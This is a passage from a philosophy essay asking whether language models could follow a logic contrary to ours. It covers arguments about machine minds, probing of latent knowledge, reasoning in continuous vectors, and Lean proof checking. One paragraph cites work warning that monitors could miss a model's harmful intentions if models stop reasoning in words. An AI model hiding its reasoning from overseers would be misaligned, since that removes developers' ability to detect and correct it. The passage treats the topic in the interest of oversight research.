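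The examples are good evidence that human speakers' intentions matter. It is less clear that models have nothing that serves the same function. Suppose a model writes that a bat is stuck in the window, then advises opening the window at dusk and avoiding the bat's teeth. Something in the model has selected the animal sense of "bat". Hattangadi and Schoubye could deny that this is an intention, but the dispute would then be about what intentions are. They also accept that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from a model's outputs. So a visitor who reads both answers about the museum still has a problem, as she would with a misprinted timetable.

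### A machine that could match Kant

In *On the Impossibility of Kantbots*, Hanna denies that any machine could think. He counts consciousness, feeling and free will as parts of intelligence, along with judging and inferring, and he holds that only living animals can have them. He gives ten reasons why there could never be a Kantbot, a conscious, intelligent computer that equalled or exceeded Kant's achievements. Several assume that only animals can be conscious, so they will not persuade anyone who doubts this.

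Another reason rests on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931. Gödel showed that if a formal system contains enough arithmetic, is consistent and has rules that a machine can apply, there is an arithmetical truth it cannot prove. Hanna says that no computer can go beyond this limit but Kant could. But Gödel's unprovable statement is true only if the system is consistent, so Kant would have to know that the system was consistent to recognise the statement's truth. People can be badly wrong about consistency, as Frege was about his own axioms. The theorems therefore don't show that humans can do what machines cannot.

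If Hanna is right that machines cannot think, none of them are logical aliens. But then their contradictory answers would not be evidence about whether some other kind of mind could have a different logic.

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) take nearly the opposite view. They start from simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understands and answers a question about the capital of France. They argue that a system that does such things also has beliefs, goals and the rest of a mental life. When sceptics object that ChatGPT is just a text predictor, Cappelen and Dever reply that a van Gogh is made of pigments in oil but is not *just* pigments in oil.

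They also warn against treating poor performance as evidence that there is no mind. Children sometimes refuse to answer because an imaginary friend told them not to, yet nobody doubts that children think. Aliens with perfect memories would be wrong to conclude that we have no minds because we cannot remember what happened 742 days ago.

Cappelen and Dever are right that something can contradict itself and still be a thinker. But some failures are evidence that something isn't thinking. If a man claims to speak Portuguese but makes no sense in any Portuguese conversation, we conclude that he doesn't speak it. The failures in the experiments look more like poor reasoning than a lack of reasoning, because they tend to increase with the difficulty of the problem and decrease when the model works through it step by step. This gives Cappelen and Dever some support, though a system trained on human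 writing might reproduce our mistakes without making them for our reasons.

### Unfamiliar contents

Cappelen and Dever also think models may have thoughts about things we have no concepts for. *Alien Contents and Alien Metasemantics* raises the further possibility that a machine's states get their meaning in a different way from ours. It describes much of this as exploratory, and neither possibility would amount to an alien logic.

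A model that reads X-rays might sort them by a feature that no human could learn to see. It would have an alien concept, but it could still apply it without violating the law of non-contradiction.

If a model had concepts unlike ours, it would be harder to tell whether its logic was also different. A model that labelled one X-ray both "healthy" and "not healthy" might be rejecting the law of non-contradiction, or it might be using "healthy" for two features that we do not distinguish. An interpreter who takes unfamiliar concepts seriously can give the second explanation for many apparent contradictions, and it is much less surprising than the first.

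### Reading beliefs from the inside

The philosopher David Chalmers wants to find out what a model believes by examining its internal states as well as its answers. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he sets researchers the goal of "thought logging", or keeping a running record of a system's beliefs, desires and similar attitudes. He considers several existing methods and finds weaknesses in each.

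Such a record would help explain the answers about the museum. If it showed a steady belief that the museum was closed on Mondays, the answer "open" would be a slip or a lie. If it showed the belief changing between the two answers, the model would have changed its mind. The record would reveal a contradiction in the model's beliefs only if it showed the model holding both beliefs at once.

However, the methods for finding beliefs may take our logic for granted. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues gave models pairs of statements that could not both be true, such as a statement and its negation. They searched for a formula that turned a model's internal numbers into probabilities, making one statement in each pair probable and the other improbable, with the two probabilities adding up to about 1. They did not use any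 information about which statements were true, but the formula still sorted true statements from false ones slightly better, on average, than the models' own answers did.

The result is impressive, but the method finds a model's knowledge by looking for something that obeys the laws of non-contradiction and excluded middle. A researcher who relied on it could not discover a model with contradictory beliefs, just as Quine's linguist could not discover a people who accepted contradictions. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues also showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that many features other than beliefs obey these laws. When they added one of two irrelevant words to each question, the method tended to detect which word had been added instead of which answer was true.

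To look for a contrary logic, researchers would need to identify beliefs in some other way, perhaps by what they cause the model to do. If altering one internal state made a model stop planning Monday trips to the museum, and altering another made it start again, researchers could check whether both states were ever active at once without assuming that they could not be.

### Reasoning without words

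A reasoning model's workings are easy to read because they are in words. Normally, a model computes a long list of numbers, called a vector, uses it to choose a word, and takes that word as part of its next input. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Shibo Hao and colleagues trained a small model to skip the words and feed the vector straight back into itself for several steps before it answered.

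When it reasoned in vectors, the model correctly answered 97% of puzzles that required searching through chains of statements like "every cat is a mammal", but with invented words. A version that reasoned in words answered 77.5% correctly. On school arithmetic problems, reasoning in vectors did worse, with about 34% correct against 43%.

The researchers found that one vector could represent several possible next steps, whereas a written step can usually express only one. The model could consider these options without accepting incompatible conclusions, just as a walker can consider two paths without concluding that each is the only way to the village. The puzzles also had correct answers by ordinary logic, and the training rewarded the model for finding them. Nobody could read the model's steps, but its success gives us no reason to think that they followed laws of logic contrary to ours.

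If a model reasoned in vectors, a law of logic contrary to ours would be harder to detect, since an observer would see the premises and the conclusion but not the inference. Tomek Korbak and colleagues raise a more urgent concern in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), warning that developers now have some chance of spotting a model's harmful intentions in its written reasoning and could lose it if models stop reasoning in words.

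### Proofs that a computer has checked

In mathematics, we can check a conclusion without knowing how anyone found it. Lean is a programming language in which people or machines can write a proof for a computer to check. Lean treats a proof of "if P then Q" as a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Applying this function to a proof of P is modus ponens, and Lean does it without the extra premise that Carroll's Tortoise kept requesting. A small central program, the kernel, checks the whole proof and rejects it if any step fails.

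Lean does not settle which logic is correct. Its rules allow explosion, so Priest could object to some of the proofs it accepts. It derives excluded middle using an axiom of choice, which an intuitionist would not accept. But Lean can list the axioms behind any proof, so an intuitionist can check whether a proof relies on the axiom of choice.

If Lean's kernel works properly and accepts a proof, then the formal statement follows from the axioms, whatever kind of mind or machine wrote the proof. Mathematicians still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 2 minus 3 equals 0, so a theorem about subtraction may not mean what it seems to. They must also check that a theorem's assumptions can all be true together. One can correctly prove that every even prime number greater than two is a perfect square, because there are no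 such primes.

A checked proof is much weaker evidence of how the model reasoned. The model may have made a hundred bad attempts before the one that passed. Google DeepMind's 2024 system AlphaProof proposed steps in Lean and learned from the proofs that Lean accepted. In such a system, the checker helps keep the reasoning logical. Even a reasoner with another logic could write proofs for Lean if it knew the rules. Priest could do so without changing his mind about the liar sentence.

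We can still infer something about the process from its results. A long proof offers so many chances to go wrong that random guessing would almost never complete one. A system that often succeeds must therefore tend to choose steps that our rules allow, at least when it is writing proofs. The same system could still give two different answers about a museum's opening hours after completing a flawless proof.
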